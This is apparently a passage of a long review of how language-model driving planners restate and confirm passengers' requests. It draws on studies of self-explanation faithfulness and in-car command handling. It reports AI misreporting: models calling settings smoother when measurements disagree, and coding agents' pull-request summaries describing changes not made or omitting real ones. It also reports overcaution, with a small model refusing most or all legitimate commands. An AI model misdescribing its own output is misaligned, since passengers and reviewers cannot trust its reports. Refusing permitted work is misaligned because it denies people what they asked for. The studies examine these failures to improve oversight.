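| Request | Steering rate (rad/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Speed (m/s) | Time to merge (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm feeling dizzy" | 0.67 | 0.25 | 3.33 | 10.2 |
| "...you can drive normally" | 0.62 | 0.22 | 3.50 | 10.0 |
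| "Be conservative" | 0.71 | 0.28 | 3.14 | 10.4 |
| "But don't be too slow" | 0.61 | 0.22 | 3.26 | 10.3 |
| "We are very late, please be quick" | 0.85 | 0.28 | 3.52 | 10.0 |

The model described its settings for the dizzy passenger as smoother, but the car steered faster and accelerated harder than when it was told to drive normally. The model also described smoother acceleration and steering for "Be conservative". That run was the slowest of all, but its average acceleration equalled that of the run for the passenger who was very late.

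Martinez-Baselga and colleagues interpret the same measurements differently, reporting that comfort-oriented requests lowered acceleration and steering rate and that requests for efficiency raised the average speed. The measurements support the claim about speed. They support the claim about comfort when the dizzy passenger is compared with the very late one (0.67 against 0.85 for steering, 0.25 against 0.28 for acceleration), but not when the comparison is with "drive normally", which is closer to what a passenger would mean by "smoother". The best comparison would be a run on the expert's own settings, but the study reports none.

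It also reports no repeated runs and no measure of spread, although MPPI builds every plan from random samples. Requests that ended in nearly the same settings give a rough idea of the spread. The "very late" request produced ratings within one point of each other whether it came after deployment or as a correction before it, and the steering rates were 0.85 and 0.90. For "don't be too slow", the ratings were also within one point, and acceleration was 0.22 and 0.25. (This assumes that the study's two tables list the corrected requests in the same order, since they label them differently.) The dizzy passenger's car differed from the normal one by 0.05 and 0.03 on these two measures, which is no more than the difference within each pair of similar requests. Her result therefore neither supports the description nor shows that it was false.

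The conservative result is harder to dismiss because its differences from normal driving are about twice as large, at 0.09 and 0.06. Possibly, because the surrounding traffic kept the same speed profile in every test, a slower car may have had to brake and accelerate more to fit in. This is a guess, and a single run cannot settle it. The ride depends on the other cars as well as on the weights, but the language model wrote "smoother" without running the planner, so its description could not account for their effect.

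Martinez-Baselga and colleagues point out that traffic also kept speeds well below the reference speed, which limited how much the car could hurry. The very late passenger was promised a car that would make up for lost time, but it merged only 0.2 seconds sooner than the dizzy passenger's car and averaged only 0.7 kilometres an hour faster. On an empty road, the car would aim for 72 kilometres an hour with the same settings. A passenger who accepted them in a traffic jam and found the drive unremarkable would have learned little about how the car would drive on an open road.

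### How well models describe their own output

The Delft model produces the settings and the description in one answer. Coding agents do something similar when they submit a pull request, which is a change to a software project with a written summary for the human reviewer. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents. They used a crude score based on signs such as whether the files named in the summary had really changed. It flagged 1.7% of the pull requests as strongly mismatched, ranging from 0.4% for one agent to 8.7% for another. In a hand-checked sample, the score caught only 55% of the mismatches.

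Annotators then sorted 432 summaries that were partly or wholly wrong. In 45.4% the summary described changes that the agent had not made, and in 22.0% it left out significant ones. The Delft descriptions have milder versions of both faults. They include "quicker steering" that may not be quicker, and they omit a drop in the collision weight. Unlike a reviewer, who can open the code, a passenger has only the summary.

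*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more reassuring: it found agents' descriptions generally coherent with their edits. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the agents averaged 0.94 and human programmers 0.93. Such measures are good at recognising that two texts share a subject but poor at detecting that they have opposite meanings. *OVITA* (Maurya, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for adjusting robots' paths through spoken-style instructions, cites an earlier failure analysis in which sentences with opposite meanings but similar wording received similar numerical representations. "More cautious near other cars" and "less cautious near other cars" would be such a pair.

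Much of the research on models' explanations has models explain why they made a choice, which is harder than writing a summary. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that is unusually relevant to planner weights. It tested two models, one of which was GPT-4o-mini, the model in the Delft system. The researchers trained it on the choices of 100 imaginary people, each of whom gave their own weights to five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area when buying a flat. The weights were random and never appeared in the training text. The researchers estimated the weights the model was using from its later choices, then asked it to report them.

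After training on choices, GPT-4o-mini's reported weights had a correlation of 0.50 with its actual weights. The correlation was about zero before that training, so these reports were not guesses from common sense. Training the model to report weights for half of the imaginary people raised the correlation to 0.75 on the other half. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, also found that training made explanations more faithful, with signs that the gain carried over to tasks outside the training.

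A correlation of 0.50 means that the reports account for about a quarter of the variation in the weights. Such reports would be a poor basis for consent, but the Delft model's task is easier because it can read its ratings in the text just above the description. The result matters more for the intention paragraph, where the model states how it understood the request and why it chose those numbers.

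A passenger wants to use the description to predict how the car will drive, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations by almost that standard. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Other language models then predicted what it would answer about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

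gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This supports letting the model that chose the settings describe them.

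Five language models made yes-or-no forecasts from the text of the explanations. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five models got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men, explaining that it avoided taking active measures. But when the pedestrians' sexes were swapped, it swerved. Passengers may predict better or worse than the five models did.

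It is less clear how much a larger model would help. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models propose edits to a text that would change their own verdict on it, and counted how often the verdict changed. That rate was 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found improvement with size in one family of open models and an upward trend in another, but no clear trend among commercial models. They suggest that size stops helping once a model is modestly capable. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so a current model would probably describe its ratings more accurately. However, the larger commercial models in the 2026 test still misled every predictor 6% to 8% of the time.

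*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, gives a more basic reason for doubt. It argues that a language model has no access to the internal processes that generate its output, so it can give a coherent justification for a wrong answer. It also notes that answers and explanations can vary between identical runs. The Delft team set the model's randomness to zero, which should reduce that variation but is not evidence of accuracy.

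### When the words have no hold on the car

Some driving models write a rationale and then produce a trajectory directly, and the two can disagree. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) examined scenes where the rationale committed the car to moving left or right, and checked which side the planned path ended on. The rationale and path agreed in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA, but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5, slightly worse than chance. The typical endpoints of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths were 1 centimetre apart, compared with 7 metres for AutoVLA.

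The researchers also changed the meaning of the rationales, for instance turning "nudge left" into "nudge right", and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase and compared the remainder with the effect of blanking the cameras. For Alpamayo-1.5, changes of meaning had 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. AutoVLA, whose words matched its motion so well, changed its path more when its rationale was removed than when the rationale's meaning was changed in most of the ways tested. Its words evidently described the path without doing much to determine it, which would be good enough for a passenger who wants to know where the car is going.

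*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found no measurable influence of the rationale on Alpamayo-1.5 in any configuration, which conflicts with the 14% to 19%. The two studies altered the rationales in different ways, but both found that visual input mattered much more than the rationale. In training experiments, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing the written reasoning barely changed planning quality, while removing information about the car's own motion and route hurt it badly.

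A planner with adjustable settings has an advantage over these systems. Ordinary software feeds the ratings into the cost function, so the numbers do control how the car drives, and anyone can inspect them. Only the description isn't guaranteed to match, and it can be replaced without changing the rest.

### Writing the description from the numbers

The most direct fix is to have a program write the description from the final weights. *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023) developed this idea for people who program spreadsheets in plain English. After the language model generates code, the system translates it systematically back into an everyday request that would produce that code, which the user can edit and resubmit. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) uses the structure of formulas in signal temporal logic, a formal language for timing requirements, to translate them into ordinary language so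 that people without training can check them.

For the Delft planner, such a program would need a sentence for each weight and a threshold below which a change is too small to mention. With a threshold of 10%, the dizzy passenger would hear that the car will accelerate and steer more smoothly, hold its speed and lane less firmly, and give less weight to small collision risks. All of this would be correct, but the last part would alarm her, perhaps needlessly, because the balance between speed and risk has not changed. A program that reported changes in that balance instead would tell her nothing about risk, and would warn the very late passenger that her car will take more risk to save time. Somebody has to choose one comparison in advance, and the program will then use it on every ride. The wording would also be stiff and would still describe the settings rather than the drive.

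Unlike the reference speed, the six weights have no everyday unit. The percentage in "twenty per cent smoother" refers to a penalty, not to the ride, and the dizzy passenger's measured acceleration was no lower than in normal driving. For the speed, "up to 72 kilometres an hour where traffic allows" would be fair, but the number alone would have been absurd in a merge at 12 or 13.

### A second model that has not heard the request

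Another option is to keep the fluent wording but have a different model write it. *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) does this for software specifications, the formal statements of what a program must guarantee. One model translates the specification back into plain English without seeing the original requirement. A separate model then judges whether the English and the requirement express the same guarantee.

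The translator is useful because it hasn't seen the original request. The Delft model has just read "I'm feeling dizzy" when it writes its description, so it could produce a plausible paragraph about gentle turns whatever numbers it had chosen. A model that received only the old and new weights would have to base its description on them. It might still correct apparent errors in its description. *FOL-Proof* (2026), which tests translations into formal logic, includes a prompt that tells the model to describe the formula as written and not repair it. For a car, the model should also receive the converted weights and the expert's values for comparison. Otherwise, given a collision rating of 5, it would make the same mistake as the first model.

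The passenger could hear this blind translation in place of the Delft description, or the judge could compare the two and hold back a proposal when they conflict. *U-Define* (2026), a tool for writing planning rules in ordinary language, advises designers to show users which of their phrases led to which rule, and to translate the final rules back into plain language for users to confirm. Its users did not find the system harder to use, but this finding does not show whether they caught errors.

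Checking by translation has known weaknesses. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates the plain English back into formal language and tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent, but it treats agreement as necessary but not sufficient. If the first model had taken "dizzy" to mean "in a hurry", every later translation could be perfect and the settings would still be wrong. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also cautions that a successful round trip is not always a reliable sign of a correct first translation. *VeriTrans* (2026) scores how similar the original and reconstructed texts are, but acknowledges that this does not test whether the formula means the same as the original.

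The full round trip, from settings to description and back, is even harder for planner settings than for logical formulas. Two formulas are either equivalent or not, but hundreds of different weight combinations would fit the words "a smoother ride". It would be reasonable to check only whether each change goes in the direction described. The check would add at least one more model call, so the passenger would wait longer.

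### Showing the drive in advance

None of these repairs addresses the gap between the settings and how the car will drive. Addressing it requires running the planner, which the car already has. The car could simulate the next few seconds under the current and proposed settings and show the person both results.

OVITA lets users change the planned paths of robot arms, wheeled robots and drones. The user gives an instruction, and a language model writes code that alters the path. The screen then shows the original and new paths, and a separate language model explains the code. In one example, the user asks the robot to drive very close to a French bulldog, and the system moves the end of the route to the dog. The user sees this on the plot and tells the system to keep the original destination. The revised path passes near the dog and ends where it should. A description saying only that the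 robot would drive closer to the dog would have fitted both the faulty path and the revised one, so it would not have revealed the error.

The system also asks whether a correction applies to the original path or the current one. The same question would have resolved the ambiguity of "faster than before" in the Delft dialogue.

Maurya and colleagues collected 690 evaluations from 30 participants, half of them robotics experts. One person could refine each path, and a different person judged the result. The judges considered 81.4% of the paths correct or nearly so, and participants rated how useful they found the explanations at 4.1 out of 5. The researchers did not test whether participants would notice deliberately wrong explanations, and they did not separate the effect of the plot from that of the text.

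The system took about 12.3 seconds per answer, against 3.2 and 0.4 for two earlier methods. The objects in its scenes stood still, and Maurya and colleagues list changing environments as future work. In a car, the preview would depend on predictions of what other drivers will do. It would also cover only one scene, while the settings stay in force for the roads that follow. The preview would also take time to compute. A ten-second merge takes 100 planning cycles, and if each needs the full 100 milliseconds, simulating one merge takes ten seconds on hardware that is also running the car. Because MPPI samples at random, a fair comparison would need several simulations.

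Pictures can also help people check formal statements. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) discusses a tool that draws requirements about time as timelines, so that people who cannot read the formulas can inspect them. But a passenger who has just complained of dizziness would have trouble studying a diagram on a screen.

The car could run the preview without showing it to her and use it to check the wording. It would simulate both versions several times and describe the new ride to her as smoother only if acceleration and steering rate fell. If the car had been on the "drive normally" settings, it could not have used that word, because in the published figures acceleration rose from 0.22 to 0.25 and steering rate from 0.62 to 0.67.

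## Which errors a confirmation can stop and which it cannot

A passenger can reject a wrong proposal only if the restatement conflicts with something she wants or knows. She therefore misses some errors even when the restatement matches the settings and she listens to every word.

### A stop request read as careful driving

The easiest error to catch is one where the model mistakes one kind of request for another. Braoui and colleagues tested their taxi's language model on 33 passenger requests, some direct and some indirect: 10 to go faster, 12 to drive comfortably and 11 to stop. It classified 32 correctly and mistook one request to stop for a request to drive carefully.

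In the taxi, that passenger would hear "You want me to drive more carefully, is this correct?" She knows she asked to stop, so she can say no without knowing anything about planners. But she might miss the error if her request was indirect. For example, a frightened passenger who wants to get out and says "I don't feel safe in here any more" might accept careful driving as a reasonable answer.

Asking for confirmation delays a stop. The taxi's question takes about four seconds and a yes takes about one more, so at 50 kilometres an hour the car travels about 70 metres before it starts to brake. If the taxi misreads the request, the passenger has to say no, repeat the request, hear a second question and say yes. That takes about 10 seconds and 140 metres, assuming that the taxi asks again after a no and needs no processing time. Braking itself takes only about 32 metres at the taxi's strongest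 setting, which cuts its speed by 3 metres per second every second. The driving tests left out the time spent talking, because Braoui and colleagues sent the stop commands directly to the driving policy at scheduled moments.

Across Braoui and colleagues' 33 requests, confirmation would have delayed ten correctly understood stop requests to catch one that was misunderstood. They call the misunderstanding relevant to safety and want future versions to prioritise recognising stop requests.

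Eleven stop requests, with one error, are too few to estimate the true error rate precisely (the 95% confidence interval is 0.2% to 41%). The taxi and the Delft system also both used small, older models, whose error rates do not describe current ones. The choice of model can make a large difference. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same 202 in-car voice commands. Each command came with details of the speaker, the vehicle's state and the available functions, and the models had to choose among seven responses, including executing the command, refusing it and asking for clarification. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, chose the reference response for 40.1% of commands, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for 89.1%. On the 20 commands that called for clarification, Llama was right 6 times and Gemini 19 times.

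### The right request at the wrong strength

Suppose a passenger asks the car to go a little faster and it prepares to go much faster. A confirmation that mentions only speeding up would match her request. She can detect the error only if the confirmation includes a quantity or a comparison that she can judge.

The settings published by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues show that a more strongly worded request does not always produce a larger change. "I am running late" and "I am running super late, be super fast" produced the same reference speed, 54 kilometres an hour, and almost the same ratings. The follow-up "We are very late, please be quick" raised the speed to 72. The description "drive faster" fits both 54 and 72 equally well.

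A passenger who asked for a smoother ride would probably have to feel it before she could tell whether the change was too large. *Vision and Language* reports that when a planner was tested on passenger-style instructions, different phrasings of the same intended action could lead to materially different trajectories. Two passengers who want the same thing could therefore hear similar restatements and get different drives.

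### An earlier instruction that drops out

Suppose a passenger asks for gentle steering at the start of a trip, then ten minutes later asks the car to pull away faster at traffic lights. The Delft model has access to her earlier request when it rates all six terms again, but Martinez-Baselga and colleagues describe no check that the new ratings respect it.

If the model drops that request, she might hear that the car will accelerate and steer more quickly. She can object if she remembers what she asked for. If the description covers only acceleration, she will probably assume the steering stays gentle. The car could avoid this ambiguity by listing the requests still in force: "Faster from the lights. Steering stays gentle, as you asked." Software would have to check this list against the new settings.

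### Side effects, mentioned and omitted

A change that gives the passenger what she wants can also have a side effect she doesn't want. For example, the dizzy passenger's higher acceleration penalty makes the car smoother but less reactive, and it applies to braking as well as speeding up. A restatement could mention both effects: "I'll brake more gently, so I may respond less sharply when traffic slows." She could then ask the car to stay farther behind the vehicle ahead.

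The passenger hears only the benefit of the change, although the model's instructions also included the drawback. A careful listener might realize that a car that avoids sudden braking could react more slowly, but most passengers have no reason to think about it. The omission may be minor, since the tests did not measure how much the change slowed the car's reactions.

The taxi's fixed question leaves out all side effects. Braoui and colleagues ran the fast and comfort policies at five traffic levels and measured two safety margins. Time headway, the time the taxi would take to reach the position of the car in front, was longer under the comfort policy at every level, averaging 6.4 seconds against 3.0 for the fast policy. Results were mixed for time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing.

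| Traffic (vehicles per hour) | Time to collision, fast policy (s) | Time to collision, comfort policy (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| 675 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| 900 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| 1,125 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| 1,350 | 6.2 | 6.4 |

At the two lightest traffic levels, the comfort policy, which a passenger gets by agreeing to "drive more carefully", had a shorter average time to collision than the other policy. Each average comes from only five simulated episodes, and neither policy crashed in any of them, so this doesn't show that the comfort policy is dangerous. But a passenger who asked for care because the taxi was closing in on other cars too quickly could not learn about this difference from the confirmation question.

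*Vision and Language* warns that a planner which gives too much weight to words such as "stop" and "wait" may brake unnecessarily, raising the risk of a rear-end collision, or get stuck at an intersection. A passenger who agrees to a more careful drive is not told about the risk from the car behind.

### The ramp-merge collision

In the Delft study's ramp-merge test, the simulated car had to slow down for a vehicle that would not make room, join the main lane, and then speed up to match the traffic. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues gave the language model two descriptions of the situation and generated a set of planner settings from each.

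The cautious description put safety before progress and required the car to be ready to stop and to enter only with a clear and safe gap. The other described the car as already in the lane with a clear path ahead, and included the sentence "No immediate collision risk is present." It called for quick acceleration and made comfort secondary. The ratings and reference speed in the table are published, and the weights and ratio are calculated from them.

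| | Cautious description | Clear-road description |
|---|---|---|
| Speed rating and weight | 3, giving 1.24 | 7, giving 3.08 |
| Acceleration rating and weight | 5, giving 0.47 | 3, giving 0.30 |
| Collision rating and weight | 8, giving 150 | 5, giving 100 |
| Collision weight ÷ speed weight | 121 | 32 |
| Reference speed | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |

The expert's ratio is 45. To lower the speed penalty by 1, the planner would accept up to 0.8 percentage points of added collision risk under the cautious settings and up to 3.1 under the clear-road settings, as long as total risk stays below 5%.

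With the cautious settings, the car kept a safe distance while yielding but was slow to regain speed after merging. When it used the clear-road settings from the start, it collided with the other vehicle. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues explain that although the car had not yet merged, the description ruled out any risk of collision, so the cost function did not prioritize avoiding one.

The settings were not extreme. The passenger who had recovered from her dizziness and said "you can drive normally" got the same reference speed and the same ratings, except for acceleration, which was 5 instead of 3. Her ratio of collision weight to speed weight was also 32, and her car completed its merge among more cooperative traffic. The study does not report a ramp-merge run with her settings, so it is unknown whether they would have led to a crash there. An engineer who saw only the settings that caused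 the collision would have had little reason to call them reckless.

The large fixed penalty for risks above 5% was also in force but did not prevent the collision. The study doesn't explain why. One possibility is that a penalty, unlike a constraint, never rules out a plan. If every sampled trajectory exceeds the threshold for the same length of time, they all receive the same penalty, so it doesn't favour any of them. The planner may also have predicted the other vehicle's movements wrongly.

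The study does not print a restatement of these settings, but a faithful one might have read, "The car has joined the lane and the road ahead is clear, so it will speed up to match the traffic." This repeats the false premise, so a passenger who saw that she was still on the ramp could reject it. If she also thought the merge was over, or could not see the other vehicle, the restatement would match her beliefs. A description in the usual Delft style would give her even less to check, because it covers only changes in driving. It might read, "The car will accelerate quickly to match the traffic," which is what most people would want on a ramp.

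The crash shows that a language model can respond sensibly to a false description and produce settings that end in a collision. The model worked from text and could not check the road. The researchers wrote the descriptions themselves and deliberately applied the clear-road settings to the whole manoeuvre, so the crash does not show how often a car would get the scene wrong. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues suggest that a future version could take its scene descriptions from the car's perception system, which would help only when that system was right.

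### A scene that changes after consent

The team also ran the ramp merge with the cautious settings while the car yielded and the clear-road settings after it had joined the lane. The car waited for a gap and then accelerated as intended. The clear-road settings had caused a collision at the start of the manoeuvre but were suitable at the end.

A passenger could not have approved that switch as it happened. Merges in the other Delft tests took about 10 seconds, while the system's longer descriptions take more than 20 seconds to read aloud. At 10 metres per second, the car would travel over 200 metres in that time. The passenger would have to approve both sets in advance, along with a rule for switching between them, such as "Careful until we've joined, then brisk." The car would then have to determine correctly when it had joined.

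Slower changes in driving conditions cause the same problem. A passenger on a dry, empty motorway agrees to quicker lane changes, and twenty minutes later the car is in heavy rain. What she heard was true when she agreed, so listening more carefully would not have helped. *Vision and Language* suggests treating a passenger's instruction as a soft constraint that must still satisfy traffic rules, and rechecking it as the scene changes.

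### A harmful request understood correctly

A passenger on a motorway feels unwell and tells the taxi to stop. The taxi asks, "You want me to stop, is this correct?" and she says yes. The taxi has interpreted her request correctly, but a lorry may still hit it from behind if it stops in a live lane.

The published taxi could not take the lorry into account. According to Braoui and colleagues, its driving policy receives eight numbers covering the passenger's command, the taxi's own speed, the speed limit, the car in front, traffic lights and pedestrian crossings, but nothing behind the taxi. Training for the stop command rewarded standing still and penalised holding or increasing speed, whatever the surroundings. This may be adequate for a simulated city street, but the confirmation question would be the same on a motorway.

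Afroze and colleagues distinguish what a person wants from whether the car should do it. A request to unlock the doors is equally clear in a parked car and at motorway speed, but the right response differs, and it can also depend on who is speaking. The right response was to refuse in 57 of their 202 scenarios. GPT-4o refused in 47 of these, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.6 Flash refused in 44 each. Wrongly acting at once was rarer. Each of these three models did so in two or three of the 161 scenarios where it should not have.

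At least 11 of the 13 requests that Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to refuse therefore received some other response, and asking for confirmation was one of the options. Confirmation is a poor substitute for refusal, because a person who asks to open the doors at motorway speed will usually say yes when asked to confirm. Afroze and colleagues conclude that a separate layer must check permissions and the vehicle's state before any function runs, which is the job of a safety filter.

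There is less evidence on harmful requests about driving style. *Vision and Language* prompted the model in its instruction-following planner to override a passenger when obeying would be unsafe, but every instruction in the test was reasonable. People had written the instructions to fit recordings of safe driving. The paper acknowledges that unsafe, contradictory or malicious instructions were not tested.

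Better language models should make fewer of the misreadings that confirmation can catch. They may also be better at recognising a dangerous request, but restating the request more clearly will not stop a person who wants it from confirming it.

### Agreeing to a ride one will not like

Even if a restatement is right about the request, the settings and the road, the passenger may still dislike the drive. When she agrees, she is partly predicting how she will feel about it, and people can be mistaken about driving styles, even their own.

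Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive a simulated course. On a later day, they rode through some of the manoeuvres as passengers, in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so the students would not recognise their own driving. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own in at least one task, and the preferred styles were on average more defensive.

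Depending on the task, 80% to 93% of the students preferred the driving style they believed was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% had identified that style wrongly. One student, riding in a replay of their own driving, said the car left more room than they would have. A passenger might similarly tell a car to "just drive the way I do" and confidently accept an accurate description of shorter gaps and later braking, even though she could be wrong about both how she drives and what she will enjoy.

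Fifteen students in a simulator without motion are a weak basis for a general claim. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) used a more realistic simulator and rural roads in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*. Of 42 participants, 10 stopped early because of motion sickness, and the remaining 32 tended to prefer a more passive style. The study could not confirm that people prefer a car that imitates their own driving.

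Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, asked 103 people to read descriptions of road, weather and traffic. The participants gave the speed at which they would drive and the speed they would want from an automated car. On average they wanted the car to go slightly slower, by about 3 kilometres an hour on main roads. The difference depended on how much they trusted automated cars, on a scale from 1 to 5:

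preferred car speed − own speed = −9.83 + 2.01 × trust

The formula sets the car's speed nearly 8 kilometres an hour below the driver's own at the lowest level of trust and practically equal to it at the highest. The study included no rides, so it shows what people expect to like. Delmas and colleagues also cite several experiments in which most participants preferred a car that drove as they did, and one in which older people preferred a faster style than their own.

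Other work gives more reason to doubt that people want a car to drive the way they do. *MAVERIC* (2023) cites a study in which participants preferred defensive driving, and aggressive drivers preferred it even more strongly. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, drivers preferred the more automated of two systems, although its lane changes were quite different from their own. *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024) notes that most drivers do not know which driving-style parameters they prefer, but also that earlier evidence on balance suggests they prefer styles like their own.

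None of these experiments had people approve a description and then ride in a car that drove that way, so they don't show how often a passenger would regret her answer. Regret is probably more likely when she names a style, such as "sporty", than when she reports dizziness, which she can already feel. Preferences also varied between tasks in the study by Basu and colleagues, so a style she enjoys on the motorway may bother her at an intersection. She would learn more from trying the new style for a few minutes, with an easy way to switch back, than from a longer description.

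### Matching remedies to failures

| Failure | Can a careful user detect it from the restatement? | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong kind of request | Yes | Restate the request; let "stop" take effect without a question |
| Wrong strength | Only with a number or a usable comparison | Give the target speed; allow adjustment on the road |
| Earlier instruction ignored | Yes, if the restatement covers it and she remembers it | List the requests still in force |
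| Side effect mentioned | Yes | Let her correct the proposal before it applies |
| Side effect omitted | No | Test the settings beforehand and add known trade-offs to the description |
| False belief about the road | Not if she shares it | Check the scene description against the car's sensors |
| Harmful request understood correctly | No, because it matches what she wants | Refusal or a safety filter |
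| Scene changes after consent | No | Set an expiry and check again when conditions change |
| Mistaken preference | No | A short trial and a simple way to undo it |

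## When the car should ask, and whom

The Delft system and Braoui and colleagues' taxi both ask the passenger to confirm every change. A designer could instead have the car ask only about changes that affect safety, or only when the language model's interpretation of the request is uncertain. Asking less often saves time and attention but leaves fewer chances to catch a misinterpretation.

The table uses invented numbers to compare these policies. Passengers make 100 requests, the model misreads 8 of them, and a passenger who hears a wrong restatement rejects it three times out of four. Of the 100 proposals, 25 affect safety and the model has low confidence in 12, and each of these groups contains 4 of the 8 misreadings. A question and its answer take 5 seconds in the taxi and about 25 seconds with one of the longer Delft descriptions.

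| The car asks about | Questions | Time at 5 seconds each | Time at 25 seconds each | Misreadings that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | 100 | 8 min | 42 min | 2 |
| Changes that affect safety | 25 | 2 min | 10 min | 5 |
| Requests the model is unsure of | 12 | 1 min | 5 min | 5 |

The two selective policies let through the same number of errors here, but different ones. A car that asks only about safety doesn't ask about misreadings that lead to harmless-looking proposals. For example, if a frightened passenger wants to get out and the model interprets this as a request for a gentler ride, the new settings look safe. If the car asks only when the model's confidence is low, it misses the confident misreadings, which could include a large increase in speed. The figure for asking every time is probably too favourable, because people who are asked the same question repeatedly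 may start to agree without listening.

### What a question has to be worth

A car can apply different policies to different changes. Asking makes sense when the loss it is likely to prevent is greater than the cost of the question:

p · d · L > c

Asking is worthwhile when p × d × L > c, where p is the probability that the model has misread the request, d is the chance that the passenger notices and rejects the error, L is the loss if the wrong settings take effect, and c is the inconvenience of asking. Suppose the passenger loses the equivalent of 60 seconds to an unwanted gentle ride before she corrects it, and d is 0.75. A 5-second question is then worth asking if p is above 11%. A 25-second description is worth giving only if p is above 56%, and at that level of doubt the car should ask what she meant instead. If the loss were a hundred times larger, the 5-second question would be worth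 asking if p were above 0.11%.

So the car should ask about a risky change even when the model's confidence seems very high, but it rarely needs to ask about a harmless change that the passenger can easily reverse. The Delft and taxi studies measured neither d nor L, so designers can use the formula as a guide but can't yet set thresholds from it.

Someone also has to decide which changes are risky. In the taxi, "drive faster" is the obvious candidate. In the Delft planner, software could ask for confirmation whenever the reference speed rises or the ratio of collision weight to speed weight falls below the expert's 45. This rule would have flagged the clear-road settings, with a ratio of 32, that led to the ramp-merge collision. It would also flag the settings for "I'm feeling better now, you can drive normally", which had the same ratio, and the passenger might wonder why normal driving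 needs her permission. It would not flag the dizzy passenger's settings, although a higher acceleration penalty can make the car slower to react. A rule based on two numbers will miss side effects that only show up in driving tests.

### Clarify, confirm or leave it to the driver

A language model could also decide when to ask. Afroze and colleagues tested this ability with their 202 in-car commands. The model could execute a command, refuse it, ask for clarification, require confirmation, leave the action to manual control, trigger an emergency response, or make no call because the car lacked the function.

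The car should ask for clarification if a command is ambiguous or leaves out something the car has to know. It should ask for confirmation if the command is clear and may be acceptable, but affects safety, access or privacy enough to require an explicit yes. Manual control means the driver should carry out the action with the car's own controls. For example, the car should obey a driver who asks for 72 degrees while parked, but ask for confirmation when a passenger in a parked car wants all the doors unlocked. If the driver wants lane assist off at highway speed, she should have to turn it off herself.

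When a remark is vague, it matters whether the car asks the passenger to clarify or to confirm. If it asks the dizzy passenger, "Would you like me to drive more gently, or to stop?", her answer gives the model information it does not have. If it asks, "I'll drive more gently, all right?", she may accept the model's best guess because it sounds helpful, even if she would rather stop.

| Model | Clarify: correct out of 20 | Confirm: correct out of 20 | Manual control: correct out of 20 | Wrongly executed, out of 161 |
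|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 9 | 7 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 16 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 19 | 19 | 16 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18 | 19 | 17 | 2 |

Overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched the reference decisions in 89.1% of cases, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 88.1%, and GPT-4o in 83.2%. These scores are too close to rank the three models. There were only 20 cases of each kind, so even 19 correct answers are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 75% to almost 100%.

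All three did worse on manual control than on confirmation. A robotaxi without pedals or a steering wheel would have to refuse commands that call for manual control or pass them to a remote operator.

The smaller Llama model wrongly executed fewer commands than the larger one, but mainly because it refused so many. A model that refuses every command has no wrong executions. When the researchers gave the smaller model detailed rules for choosing among the seven decisions, it refused 17 of the 41 commands it should have carried out. Without those rules it refused 37, and with only general advice about vehicle safety it refused all 41.

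Afroze and colleagues wrote the reference decisions themselves, using the same rules they gave the models. High agreement therefore shows that a model can apply these rules, not that the rules are right. Other people might think, for example, that a passenger in a parked car should be able to unlock the doors without being asked to confirm. The researchers corrected some scenarios and decisions after a pilot run and recommend that future studies use independent annotators.

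They also assumed perfect transcription and correct information about who was speaking. The two or three errors in 161 cases show that a capable model can still skip a question it should have asked. They don't indicate how often a car on the road would act wrongly, because the commands were chosen to cover the boundaries between decisions.

### Thresholds for unsafe requests

*Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) uses fixed numerical thresholds to choose the response. Its simulated driving system, Jev-AD, uses Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI released to a limited group in September 2026. Jev answers predefined questions with a probability for each possible answer and doesn't write text.

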